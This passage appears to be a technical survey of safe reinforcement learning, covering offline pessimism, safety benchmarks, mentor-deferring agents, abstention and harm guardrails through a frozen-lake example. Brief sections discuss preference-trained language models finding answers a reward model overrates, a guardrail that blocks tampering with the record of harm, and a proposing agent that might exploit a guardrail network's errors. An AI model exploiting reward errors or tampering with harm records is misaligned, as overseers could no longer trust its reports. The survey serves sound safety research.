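Offline agents sometimes behave well for reasons that have little to do with their rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained about 16,000 agents. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often hopped better than the policies that had produced the data, and they stayed upright longer.

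Li and colleagues explain this by two effects that work together, the first of which is pessimism. A pessimistic agent gives unrecorded situations a very low value, so it looks for a policy that stays within the recorded ones as long as possible. They prove that such an agent approximately solves a decision process with a constraint on leaving the data. If all recorded rewards are zero, all policies that never leave the data are equally good.

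The second effect is a bias in how people collect data. The recordings stopped when the robot fell, so the long ones show it staying upright. A policy that stays within the data for a long time therefore doesn't fall, even if the reward has no penalty for falling.

The effect disappeared without this bias. In the datasets for a running robot, every recording had the same length, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitators. Varied data also weakened the effect, because it gave agents more ways to stay within the data, including bad ones. The effect also depended on the algorithm. Two methods proven to be pessimistic performed best with wrong rewards, while conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with them on the walking robot.

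Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning is "intrinsically safe" if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within those states. They tested this by deleting every recorded step that had a safety cost and then running ordinary pessimistic methods. These performed comparably to the best specialised methods, except on tasks where a robot had to circle within a safe region.

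### When pessimism learns to do harm

The same tendency to stay within the data can lead an agent into danger. Suppose 309 drivers set out across the lake last winter and nine went through the ice. The log comes from the office car park, so it contains only the 300 who arrived, each with a reward of about 1. With the margins used above, the lower bound is 0.81 for the ice and 0.17 for the road. The pessimistic agent therefore drives onto the lake, and more records of the same kind would make it more confident in that choice.

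Jin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to this log. They assume that each recorded reward and next state follows the true probabilities for that state and action, and removing the failed crossings breaks that assumption. Li and colleagues' condition is just as easy to misjudge, because every state in the log looks safe.

Even complete records don't protect against a harm that the reward leaves out. If each crossing weakens the ice for skaters but the reward measures only minutes saved, the agent's margin covers its uncertainty about minutes saved, but not the unrecorded harm to skaters.

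A learner that stays close to its data also copies any harmful behavior in them. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained imitators on recordings of a simulated running robot with a speed limit. Imitating all the recordings gave an average safety cost of 106, against a limit of 20. Their method imitates only a selected subset, which reduced the cost to 3. It learns to rank recordings by safety from pairs of short clips labeled with which clip is safer, then uses 200 yes-or-no labels to test whether the selected subset is safe enough.

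The procedure issues a certificate only if the test succeeds. The certificate states that at most 25% of the selected recordings are unsafe, with a 10% chance of being issued wrongly. The procedure issued certificates on 4 of 15 tasks, although the resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on 12. The certificate covers the training data and not the policy, so it would give little assurance on the lake, where one unsafe recording in four is far too many.

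### Safety benchmarks for offline learning

Most offline safety methods rely on explicit cost labels. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, the standard test for these methods. It has 38 tasks and more than 75,000 recordings from two robot simulators, Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, and a driving simulator, MetaDrive. To get varied data, Liu and colleagues trained expert policies under different cost limits and removed recordings that were too similar.

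Each task is a constrained decision process, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode does not exceed the limit. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the standard evaluation uses limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that imitating only the safe recordings gave an average cost of 0.60 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, though with low rewards. CPQ, which learns action values and penalises unsafe or unfamiliar actions, had an average cost of 3.15. Liu and colleagues attribute this higher cost to poor cost estimates. An agent that looks for actions with low estimated costs tends to find those whose costs it underestimates. When the researchers falsely relabelled some dangerous recordings as low-cost and highly rewarded, the costs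 of several methods rose sharply.

Newer methods ask whether a state is feasible, meaning that some policy could avoid every future violation from there. This makes them better suited to traps than a limit on total cost, because they can recognise a state from which harm is already unavoidable. With $h(s)$ positive when state $s$ violates the constraint, the hazard of a starting state is

$$\min_\pi \max_t h(s_t)$$

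A state is feasible if its hazard is at most zero. FISOR, a method from 2024, estimates from the data which states are feasible. It seeks reward in those states and reduces violations in the others. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) described it as the leading method for strict cost limits.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keep this division but train the policy differently. They tested their method, FOCAL, with stricter cost limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two. FOCAL met the limit on all 26 tasks, as did FISOR, but none of the other six methods they compared did. The table gives average reward and cost for some of the methods, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

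| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all data | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 |
| CPQ | 0.05, 11.51 | 0.32, 5.28 | −0.06, 0.24 |
| FISOR | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |

FOCAL also runs faster than FISOR, taking 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR. *DexDICE* (2026) trains without reward or cost labels, using ten high-reward recordings, ten safe ones and a large unlabelled set. It met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark.

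A method can meet the cost limit and still commit violations. In MetaDrive, where the limit is 5, a normalized cost of 0.70 means an average of 3.5 units of cost per episode. So even the methods that reason about feasibility haven't shown that they can avoid a mistake that must never happen.

### Language models trained on preferences

Training a language model on human preferences raises the same problem. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The usual formula, which Haroon and Fleming also use for their clips, gives the probability that a person prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ as

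$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

where $r$ is the score from the reward model. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The comparisons are a fixed dataset, and the training searches through far more answers than people ever compared, so it tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a system writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For most answers, the true quality and the error in the score each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one answer in a hundred is unfamiliar, with a quality of −2 and errors five times as large. The system picks an unfamiliar answer about 2% of the time when it keeps the highest-scoring of 10 answers, and about 63% of the time when it keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000. More searching makes the result worse because the highest scores come increasingly from the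 largest errors.

A pessimistic developer can subtract a margin for uncertainty from each answer's score. If the margin is three standard deviations of the error, familiar answers lose 3 points and unfamiliar ones lose 15, and the chance of picking an unfamiliar answer from 1,000 falls to about 0.1%. The developer might train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of their disagreement. This fails if all the models learned the same mistake from the same comparisons, because they will all give similar scores that are too high.

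The more common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, KL measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Like offline methods that stay close to their data, this discourages answers that the original model would rarely give. It offers no protection from a harmful answer that the original model gives often and people like. If raters prefer confident medical advice and can't tell when it is wrong, the reward leaves out the harm, just as the drivers' log leaves out the damage to the ice.

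If the developer can collect new comparisons, overrated answers become useful. An optimistic system shows raters answers that might be much better than currently estimated. A system based on posterior sampling can draw two reward models at random, find the answer each scores highest and ask a rater to compare them. Either way, a bad answer usually uses up one comparison, and the rater's choice corrects its score.

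Mistakes made during this exploration are recoverable as long as the raters only read the answers. But if a patient follows an answer's advice or a program runs its commands, one overrated answer can do permanent harm. A developer can therefore explore with raters but use a pessimistic score to choose what the system does for its users.

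## Can a pessimistic agent still learn by acting?

A pessimistic agent that learns from a fixed log keeps to the actions the log covers. It would do much the same if it could also act, because it refuses any action that looks bad under even one plausible hypothesis. Refusing doesn't teach it what the action would have done. To learn more without taking the risk itself, it needs another source of evidence. Most designs give it a mentor who chooses the action whenever the agent asks. Others let it do nothing in unfamiliar situations, or expose it to the dangers in simulation first.

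### A pessimist that asks questions

In Cohen and Hutter's design, the plausible set holds the most probable hypotheses up to a share $\beta$ of the posterior, so a higher $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic. At each step, the agent follows the policy

$$\arg\max_\pi \min_{h \in P_\beta} V_h^\pi$$

where $P_\beta$ is the plausible set and $V_h^\pi$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from now on if $h$ is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. As with any fixed share, the set can leave out a disaster whose probability is below $1-\beta$.

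This rule alone could keep the commuter on the road for good, so the agent sometimes lets the mentor choose. It uses posterior sampling, but only to decide when to ask:

1. It draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about how the mentor behaves, each from its posterior.
2. It works out $X$, the value of behaving like that mentor in that environment.
3. It works out $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
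4. It draws a random number $Z$, for example between 0 and 2, and asks the mentor if $X > Y + Z$. It also asks whenever $Y$ is 0.

Suppose the road gives the commuter a worst-case value of 0.5, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the mentor knows a route worth 0.9. When she draws that possibility, she asks the mentor when $Z$ is below 0.4, which has probability 0.2, so she asks on about 2% of mornings. If she draws the dangerous hypothesis that the ice is thick, she only hands the choice to the mentor, who knows that the ice is thin and takes the road. An ordinary posterior-sampling agent that drew the same hypothesis would drive onto the lake.

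Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's would from the same position, and that the probability of asking the mentor shrinks to zero. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that every reward the agent receives exceeds some small positive number. They don't assume resets or recurring states. But the theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes, and, as with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up.

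Pessimism does not permanently reduce performance, because the hypotheses in the plausible set eventually predict the results of the agent's actions correctly. If the mentor's policy kept looking better, the agent would keep asking the mentor and learn to predict the results of that policy too. Its worst-case estimate for the mentor's policy would then be accurate, and the agent would adopt that policy.

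The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however close $\beta$ is to 1.

### Leaving first times to the mentor

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, for instance driving onto the lake. Now imagine a twin of the true environment that is identical until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. If the agent's prior gives the twin a probability of $w_E$, the probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

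$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

The mentor may still cause $E$, but if the mentor never would, $E$ probably never happens. The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

The proof relies on the twin staying in the plausible set. As long as $E$ has never happened, the twin has predicted everything exactly as well as the truth has, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to the truth. The posterior probability of the truth seldom falls far. For example, the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its prior value is at most one in a hundred. The twin therefore stays in the set if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a worst-case value above 0, and if there is none, it asks.

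This argument mirrors the proof that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Both use an imaginary world that the agent's observations can't rule out until it crosses. An asymptotically optimal agent has to cross because the next crossing might bring bliss, while a sufficiently pessimistic one refuses because the first crossing might bring ruin.

The twin must be among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment that a program can simulate within chosen limits on time and memory. They restrict $E$ to events that a program can recognise within slightly tighter limits.

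The theorem also stops applying to an event once that event has a precedent. If the mentor crosses the lake in a January cold spell, the agent may later drive onto it in March. Driving onto it in March is a separate event and may still be unprecedented. But the twin for that event is a more specific hypothesis, so it probably has a lower prior probability, and protecting against the March crossing requires a $\beta$ even closer to 1.

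### How much caution the guarantee needs

If the twin has a prior probability of 0.001, a $\beta$ of 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the bound down to 1%, the designer must set $\beta$ to 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while first, so that the true environment starts with a higher probability.

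An agent this pessimistic also distrusts the road. Suppose the commuter knows that every other route would trap her. She starts with a probability of 1/2 that the road is always safe, and a probability of $\frac{1}{2i(i+1)}$ that trip number $i$ is fatal. After $n$ safe trips, the probability she gives to a later trip being fatal is $1/(n+2)$, and she trusts the road only when this falls below $1-\beta$. The mentor has to choose for her on the first 19 mornings if $\beta$ is 0.95, and on the first 99,999 mornings, or for about 274 years, if $\beta$ is 0.99999.

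A prior that gives less weight to such warnings would shorten the wait. But it might also lower $w_E$ for real dangers, which would weaken the safety bound. The designer would have to know which warnings to take seriously, and the theorem was meant to make that unnecessary.

Computation is also an obstacle, because the agent has to update a posterior over a huge class of environments and then find the policy with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter say this is feasible only when the class is very simple, and they offer the design as a model for practical approximations. A smaller class makes the computation easier but is more likely to leave out the true environment or a relevant twin.

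### Copying the mentor and learning from it

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) uses a stricter rule. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. The commuter would cross the lake only after seeing the mentor cross it.

In return, she gets a guarantee that covers losses from the start, which no agent can have in general environments with traps. Plaut and colleagues report that the agent's average regret goes to zero as it becomes more far-sighted, even if the mentor usually acts suboptimally. The mentor only has to avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. If the mentor takes a safe shortcut on 5% of trips, the agent has a 99% chance of seeing it within 90 trips with the mentor.

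But the method assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. If no situation ever recurred exactly, the agent would never find a precedent.

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, explores only by deferring to its mentor, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its design adapts that of Inq, the strongly optimal agent that plans expeditions to gather information. Mentee considers following the mentor for $m$ steps, for every $m$, and estimates how much this would teach it about both the environment and the mentor. For each $m$, it takes its $m$ most recent estimates, multiplies each by $\eta/m$, where $\eta$ sets how readily it asks, and caps the results at 1. If $A_m$ is the average of these results, it defers with probability

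$$\frac{A_1}{1 \times 2} + \frac{A_2}{2 \times 3} + \frac{A_3}{3 \times 4} + \dots$$

The weights add up to 1, so when the agent has enough to learn, it asks the mentor every time. Including earlier estimates makes the agent likely to stay with the mentor long enough to finish a lesson that takes several steps.

Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so the probability that it defers to its mentor eventually shrinks to zero. By then it can predict what would happen if it followed the mentor, and it does at least as well as the mentor as long as its planning horizon doesn't keep growing. It did better than its mentor in a gridworld with traps. Its curiosity takes up the mentor's time but doesn't lead it to explore dangerous places on its own.

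But when Mentee isn't asking, it maximises expected reward over all its hypotheses. If it assigns probability 0.6 to the ice being thick, it crosses the lake on the first morning it doesn't defer, as the Bayes-optimal agent would. A pessimist with both hypotheses in its plausible set would stay on the road. Cohen and colleagues state that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that the agent may destroy itself by generalising badly from what it knows.

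### What a mentor may not notice

A mentor can either demonstrate actions or veto dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues consider a veto the better method when the mentor reliably recognises danger, because it interferes with the agent as little as possible. But a mentor may avoid some dangerous plans only because they are complicated or unfamiliar. A local driver who has never thought of crossing the lake may see nothing wrong with it when the agent proposes it.

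Demonstration works better here because the agent can benefit from the mentor's habits even when the mentor couldn't explain why they are safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the probability that their agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, as long as a program can identify those actions within the limits on time and memory.

This protection ends when the agent asks for help somewhere the mentor doesn't know. The mentor then has to choose, and a guarantee that only the mentor will do something for the first time doesn't stop the mentor from doing it by mistake. Small risks also add up. A mentor with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster per trip has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trips, so an agent that matches this mentor isn't safe.

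### When an agent can stop asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian calculation with a measure of similarity. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees its payoffs, just as a driver who makes it across a frozen lake doesn't learn how likely the ice was to break.

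They assume that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ the mentor's action there. For some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

If the mentor crossed on ice 31 cm thick, crossing on 30 cm should be almost as safe.

This assumption isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

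The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The agent asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong half the time. Each wrong guess has only about a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

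The mentor's policy is hard to learn here because it changes arbitrarily from section to section. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, the mentor might cross whenever the ice is thicker than a fixed limit that the agent doesn't know. For this class, they must also assume that no narrow range of thicknesses is too likely, because an adversary could otherwise keep choosing thicknesses near the limit.

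Their algorithm gives a weight to each candidate for the mentor's policy, and in each round it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws one candidate at random according to the weights and looks up which action that candidate recommends.
3. It searches its record for the most similar situation in which it saw the mentor take this action.
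4. If that situation is similar enough, it takes the action. If not, it asks.

The random draw resembles posterior sampling, except that the hypotheses are about the mentor and the agent can act on a hypothesis only in situations similar to a precedent. Learning from the mentor's answers limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each mistake adds. Together, they make the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question go to zero as the planned length of the run grows.

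The total risk of disaster has to shrink as runs get longer, because even if the average risk per round goes to zero, the risks can still add up to certain disaster. The total doesn't decrease during a run, but it is lower in a longer run because the agent requires closer precedents from the start.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with traps. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, under similar assumptions. They compare the agent with the mentor, each run separately from the same starting state, so an agent that chooses hell while the mentor chooses heaven has regret in nearly every round.

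The proof divides regret into a part that comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and a part that comes from ending up in worse states. Since the agent never sees its payoffs, the earlier safety guarantee holds for every suitable payoff function at once. That includes functions that measure how likely the agent is to reach each set of states, so an agent that avoids catastrophe under all of them must end up in states much like the mentor's.

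For reward, only the average regret goes to zero. With $n$ features describing each situation, both regret and the number of questions to the mentor grow roughly like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an agent asks in 10% of a million rounds with two features and in 53% with ten, where the rate would fall to 10% only after $10^{22}$ rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting from a fixed dataset, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation.

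### Recognising unfamiliar situations

These results also depend on measuring similarity correctly. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps for spots above 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm should count as dissimilar, even though they look almost identical. The agent needs a reliable measure of how far the present situation is from its precedents, but it doesn't need to know why they differ.

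Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports tests of this ability in CoinRun, a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then gave the agent various methods for deciding when to hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level.

Some established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including an ensemble, did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent had no strong preference for any action worked better. Asking with a fixed probability at every step also worked better, because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. Asking at random steps works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game, whereas an agent crossing thin ice would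 need to ask before its first mistake.

Even an agent that reliably detects when it is unsure needs someone to answer its questions. Plaut argues that constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and that people may respond too slowly to check every action. Asking only when unsure reduces the supervisors' work, but the agent still needs something safe to do while it waits.

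### Learning when to do nothing

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. In each round, it sees a situation described by $n$ numbers. If it abstains, its reward is 0. If it commits, it runs an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in the most familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

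An agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret, as in the case against optimism. But caution also fails if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose all 1,000 rounds are so unfamiliar that the agent can't tell whether committing gives 1 every time or −999 every time. Abstaining in every round leads to a regret of 1,000 if committing was good, and committing even once leads to a regret of at least 999 if it was bad, so no rule can keep regret small in both cases.

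Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the most familiar situation. It divides this region into small cells, then keeps the average reward $\hat r$ for each cell. With $k$ commitments in a cell so far, it stops committing there once

$$\hat r + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

where $\gamma(k)$ is a margin for chance that shrinks as $k$ grows, $w$ is the width of a cell and $L$ limits how fast reward can change. It abstains everywhere outside the region.

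Inside the region, this rule is optimistic, because the agent keeps committing until the data show that a cell is bad. The possible losses are limited because the region's radius is only $\ln T$ for $T$ rounds. With a million rounds and $L$ equal to 1, a mistake there loses at most about 14, which later rewards can make up for. Outside the region, where losses could be far larger, the agent is completely pessimistic.

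The regret bound has one part for learning inside the region and another for abstaining outside it:

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\bar\nu(\ln T)$$

up to constants, where $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ is the probability that a situation falls outside the region. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret goes to zero, but this may be slow. If the probability of a situation at distance $r$ or more is $1/r$, the agent abstains in about 7% of a million rounds. With two features, the region already contains about 600,000 cells, so in a million rounds the agent can try most of them only a few times.

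The guarantee also requires that the agent survive its mistakes. The trusted region grows with the number of rounds because more rounds give the agent more time to recover, but a commuter who drowns in her trusted region has no later rounds. Liaw and Plaut point out that the agent can recover from any loss in their model if $T$ is large enough, and they suggest traps as a better model of errors that can't be recovered from.

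### Looking for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm

Pessimism can also serve as a check on another agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm may be too high. The true probability is unknown, so they bound it by searching for a hypothesis that is both plausible and cautious. The guardrail picks the hypothesis $h$ that maximises

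$$w(h) \times \Pr(\text{harm} \mid h)$$

and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm.

Suppose the ice is thick with posterior probability 0.97 and thin with probability 0.03. Thick ice has a 0.1% chance of breaking, and thin ice has a 90% chance. The average risk is about 2.8%, so a guardrail that rejects average risks above 10% lets the commuter cross. The cautious guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by its risk and selects the hypothesis with the larger product. The products are 0.00097 for thick ice and 0.027 for thin ice, so it selects thin ice, returns a risk estimate of 90% and rejects the crossing.

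Bengio and colleagues prove that this figure is eventually at least as high as the true risk if the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. An agent that learns as it acts breaks this condition because its observations depend on what it has learned. For that case, they rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any of the kept hypotheses. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the truth, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

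As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the guarantee can require extreme caution. If the truth has a prior probability of 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00005, so the agent must take even very improbable warnings into account.

One experiment tested the guardrails on a ten-armed bandit that explodes, ending the episode, if a reward is too high. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a large $\alpha$, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion during the episode. A designer therefore has to set the limit for a whole episode rather than for one action.

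The approach can also address tampering with the record of harm. One hypothesis may define harm as whatever the record shows, and another as what actually happens. They make the same predictions as long as the record is accurate, so data can't separate them. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both, and if the second hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

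None of this helps if the truth is missing from the hypotheses. Suppose that in all the commuter's hypotheses, ice thickness depends only on the weather, but a warm underwater spring keeps the ice thin in one part of the lake. With more data, her posterior settles on the hypotheses that best predict what she sees, and these may all predict that the ice over the spring is safe. The guardrail can choose only among those hypotheses, so it lets her cross.

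Bengio and colleagues list over-caution and the amount of computation the posterior requires among the open problems. They suggest addressing over-caution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, and reducing the computation by training a neural network to estimate the probabilities in advance. But a network makes errors, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit them.

### Meeting disasters in simulation

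Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed letting the agent experience catastrophes where they do no harm. First, the agent tries out policies in a simulation, or human overseers judge what the policies would have done. Then it has to act for real, using the best policy it found.

Testing on ordinary situations would take too long if disasters are rare. If a policy causes a disaster in one in a million situations, the agent needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Taylor proposes drawing some of the test situations from a guess about where each policy would fail. The agent then corrects for having chosen those situations on purpose, so that it doesn't overestimate how common they are.

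The guess can be poor, as long as it doesn't make any dangerous situation too unlikely. Each situation in which a policy would cause a disaster accounts for some share of the policy's total risk. If the guess gives each of these situations a probability of at least a hundredth of its share, then each test has at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The agent then needs only about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

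In the lake example, a designer who suspects thin ice could simulate a thousand warm mornings and see which policies send the car onto the lake. The agent would learn to stay off it without endangering anyone. But if nobody thinks of the warm spring under the ice, the simulations will leave out the thin ice above it, and the tests won't reveal that danger. The designer also has to know how often each situation will arise in real use, and at least one policy has to avoid disaster in all of them.

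The simulation also has to confine the agent. If the agent can affect the outside world during the first phase, its mistakes are no longer harmless.

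## Can a learner be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about harm?

Kosoy's principle is that an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about the rest. This is easier to apply if the designer records harm separately from reward. The agent can then assume that an untried route is fast and still refuse to take it until it has evidence that the route is safe. These designs have to start with some knowledge of what is safe, and most limit average harm without ruling harm out.

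### Putting harm in a constraint

In a constrained decision process, where a cost signal measures harm, let $J_r(\pi,h)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in an episode if hypothesis $h$ is true, and $J_c(\pi,h)$ the total cost it can expect. With $h^*$ for the true environment and $d$ for the limit, the agent's task is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,h^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi,h^*) \le d$$

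The best policy may have to be random. Suppose crossing the lake saves time but damages the car one time in five, each accident counts as 1 unit of harm, and the limit on expected harm is 0.05 per day. Crossing every day has an expected harm of 0.2 per day, so the commuter does best by crossing with probability 0.25.

This policy meets the limit every day, yet it has a 99.4% chance of causing at least one accident within 100 days.

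### Optimism about both

An agent can be optimistic about the whole problem at once. OptCMDP, an algorithm from 2020, looks for the policy and the plausible hypothesis that together promise the most reward:

$$\max_{\pi,\; h \in P} J_r(\pi,h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi,h) \le d$$

It therefore checks the cost under a hypothesis it chose for its high reward. If thick ice is plausible, crossing has zero cost under that hypothesis, and the agent drives onto the ice even if it is probably thin. Over $K$ episodes, the bounds on OptCMDP's regret and on its total cost above the limit both grow like $\sqrt{K}$. The average excess per episode shrinks to zero, but this doesn't prevent a commuter from drowning in the first episode.

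Some guarantees of "zero" violation allow early harm too. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, prove one for an optimistic algorithm, C-UCRL, and one for a posterior-sampling algorithm, C-PSRL. They set the limit at 0, let the cost $c_t$ of each step run from −1 to 1, and define the violation over $T$ steps as

$$\max\left(0,\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right)$$

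Staying below the limit at one step therefore cancels an equal excess at an earlier step. To offset earlier excesses, both algorithms aim below the real limit by a multiple of $\sqrt{\ln t / t}$, which is 0.21 at step 100 and 0.03 at step 10,000. Offsetting makes sense for the average power use of a wireless sensor, one of their examples, but a safe day on the road can't make up for a drowning. Their main results also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy, which rules out traps.

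C-PSRL draws one hypothesis and applies the stricter limit under that hypothesis alone, so if it draws the hypothesis that the ice is thick, the agent can end up on the lake. It also needs more room below the limit than C-UCRL. C-UCRL's plausible set almost certainly contains the true environment, where some policy meets the stricter limit, but C-PSRL may draw a hypothesis under which no policy meets it. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore assume that some policy stays well below the limit, and they bound C-PSRL's violations only on average over the prior.

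### Optimism about reward only

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. For each action in each state, the algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to the estimated cost and a larger bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. It also assumes the most favourable plausible transition probabilities, and the margin on the cost is wide enough to cover the error this introduces. Together, the reward bonus and the optimistic transitions offset the caution about cost. In the paper's simulations, OptPess-LP, a similar algorithm without the optimistic transitions, kept to its safe starting policy for long stretches.

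DOPE needs a safe starting policy whose expected cost $d_0$ is known and strictly below the limit $d$. At first the margins are so wide that even this policy can fail the pessimistic test, so the agent simply follows it for a number of episodes of the order of

$$\frac{S^2 A H^4}{(d-d_0)^2}$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode. After that, it chooses its own policies. With high probability every policy it uses meets the limit, and its regret over $K$ episodes is at most of the order of $SH^3\sqrt{AK}/(d-d_0)$. If the gap between $d_0$ and $d$ is half as large, the agent needs four times as many initial episodes, and the regret bound doubles.

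This gap also allows the learner to experiment. Suppose the road has a cost of 0, the limit is 0.05, and the commuter has never tried the ice, so she assumes that crossing it has a cost of 1. Even under this assumption, she can cross with probability 0.05 each day and stay within the limit, and the bonus gives her a reason to cross that often. On average, she first drives onto the ice on day 20. DOPE's margin for an untried action is larger than 1, so it would cross less often, but it could still cross. The guarantee keeps the expected cost of each day's policy within the limit, but an accident can still happen.

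A designer can't fix this by setting the limit to zero, because costs are never negative and so no starting policy could have a cost strictly below the limit. If the starting policy has zero cost, lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the number of initial episodes by 10,000.

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a simulated video stream. The agent had to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast connection in at most half of the steps on average. DOPE's policies stayed within the limit throughout learning. OptCMDP learned faster but far exceeded the limit while learning.

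### Growing the safe set

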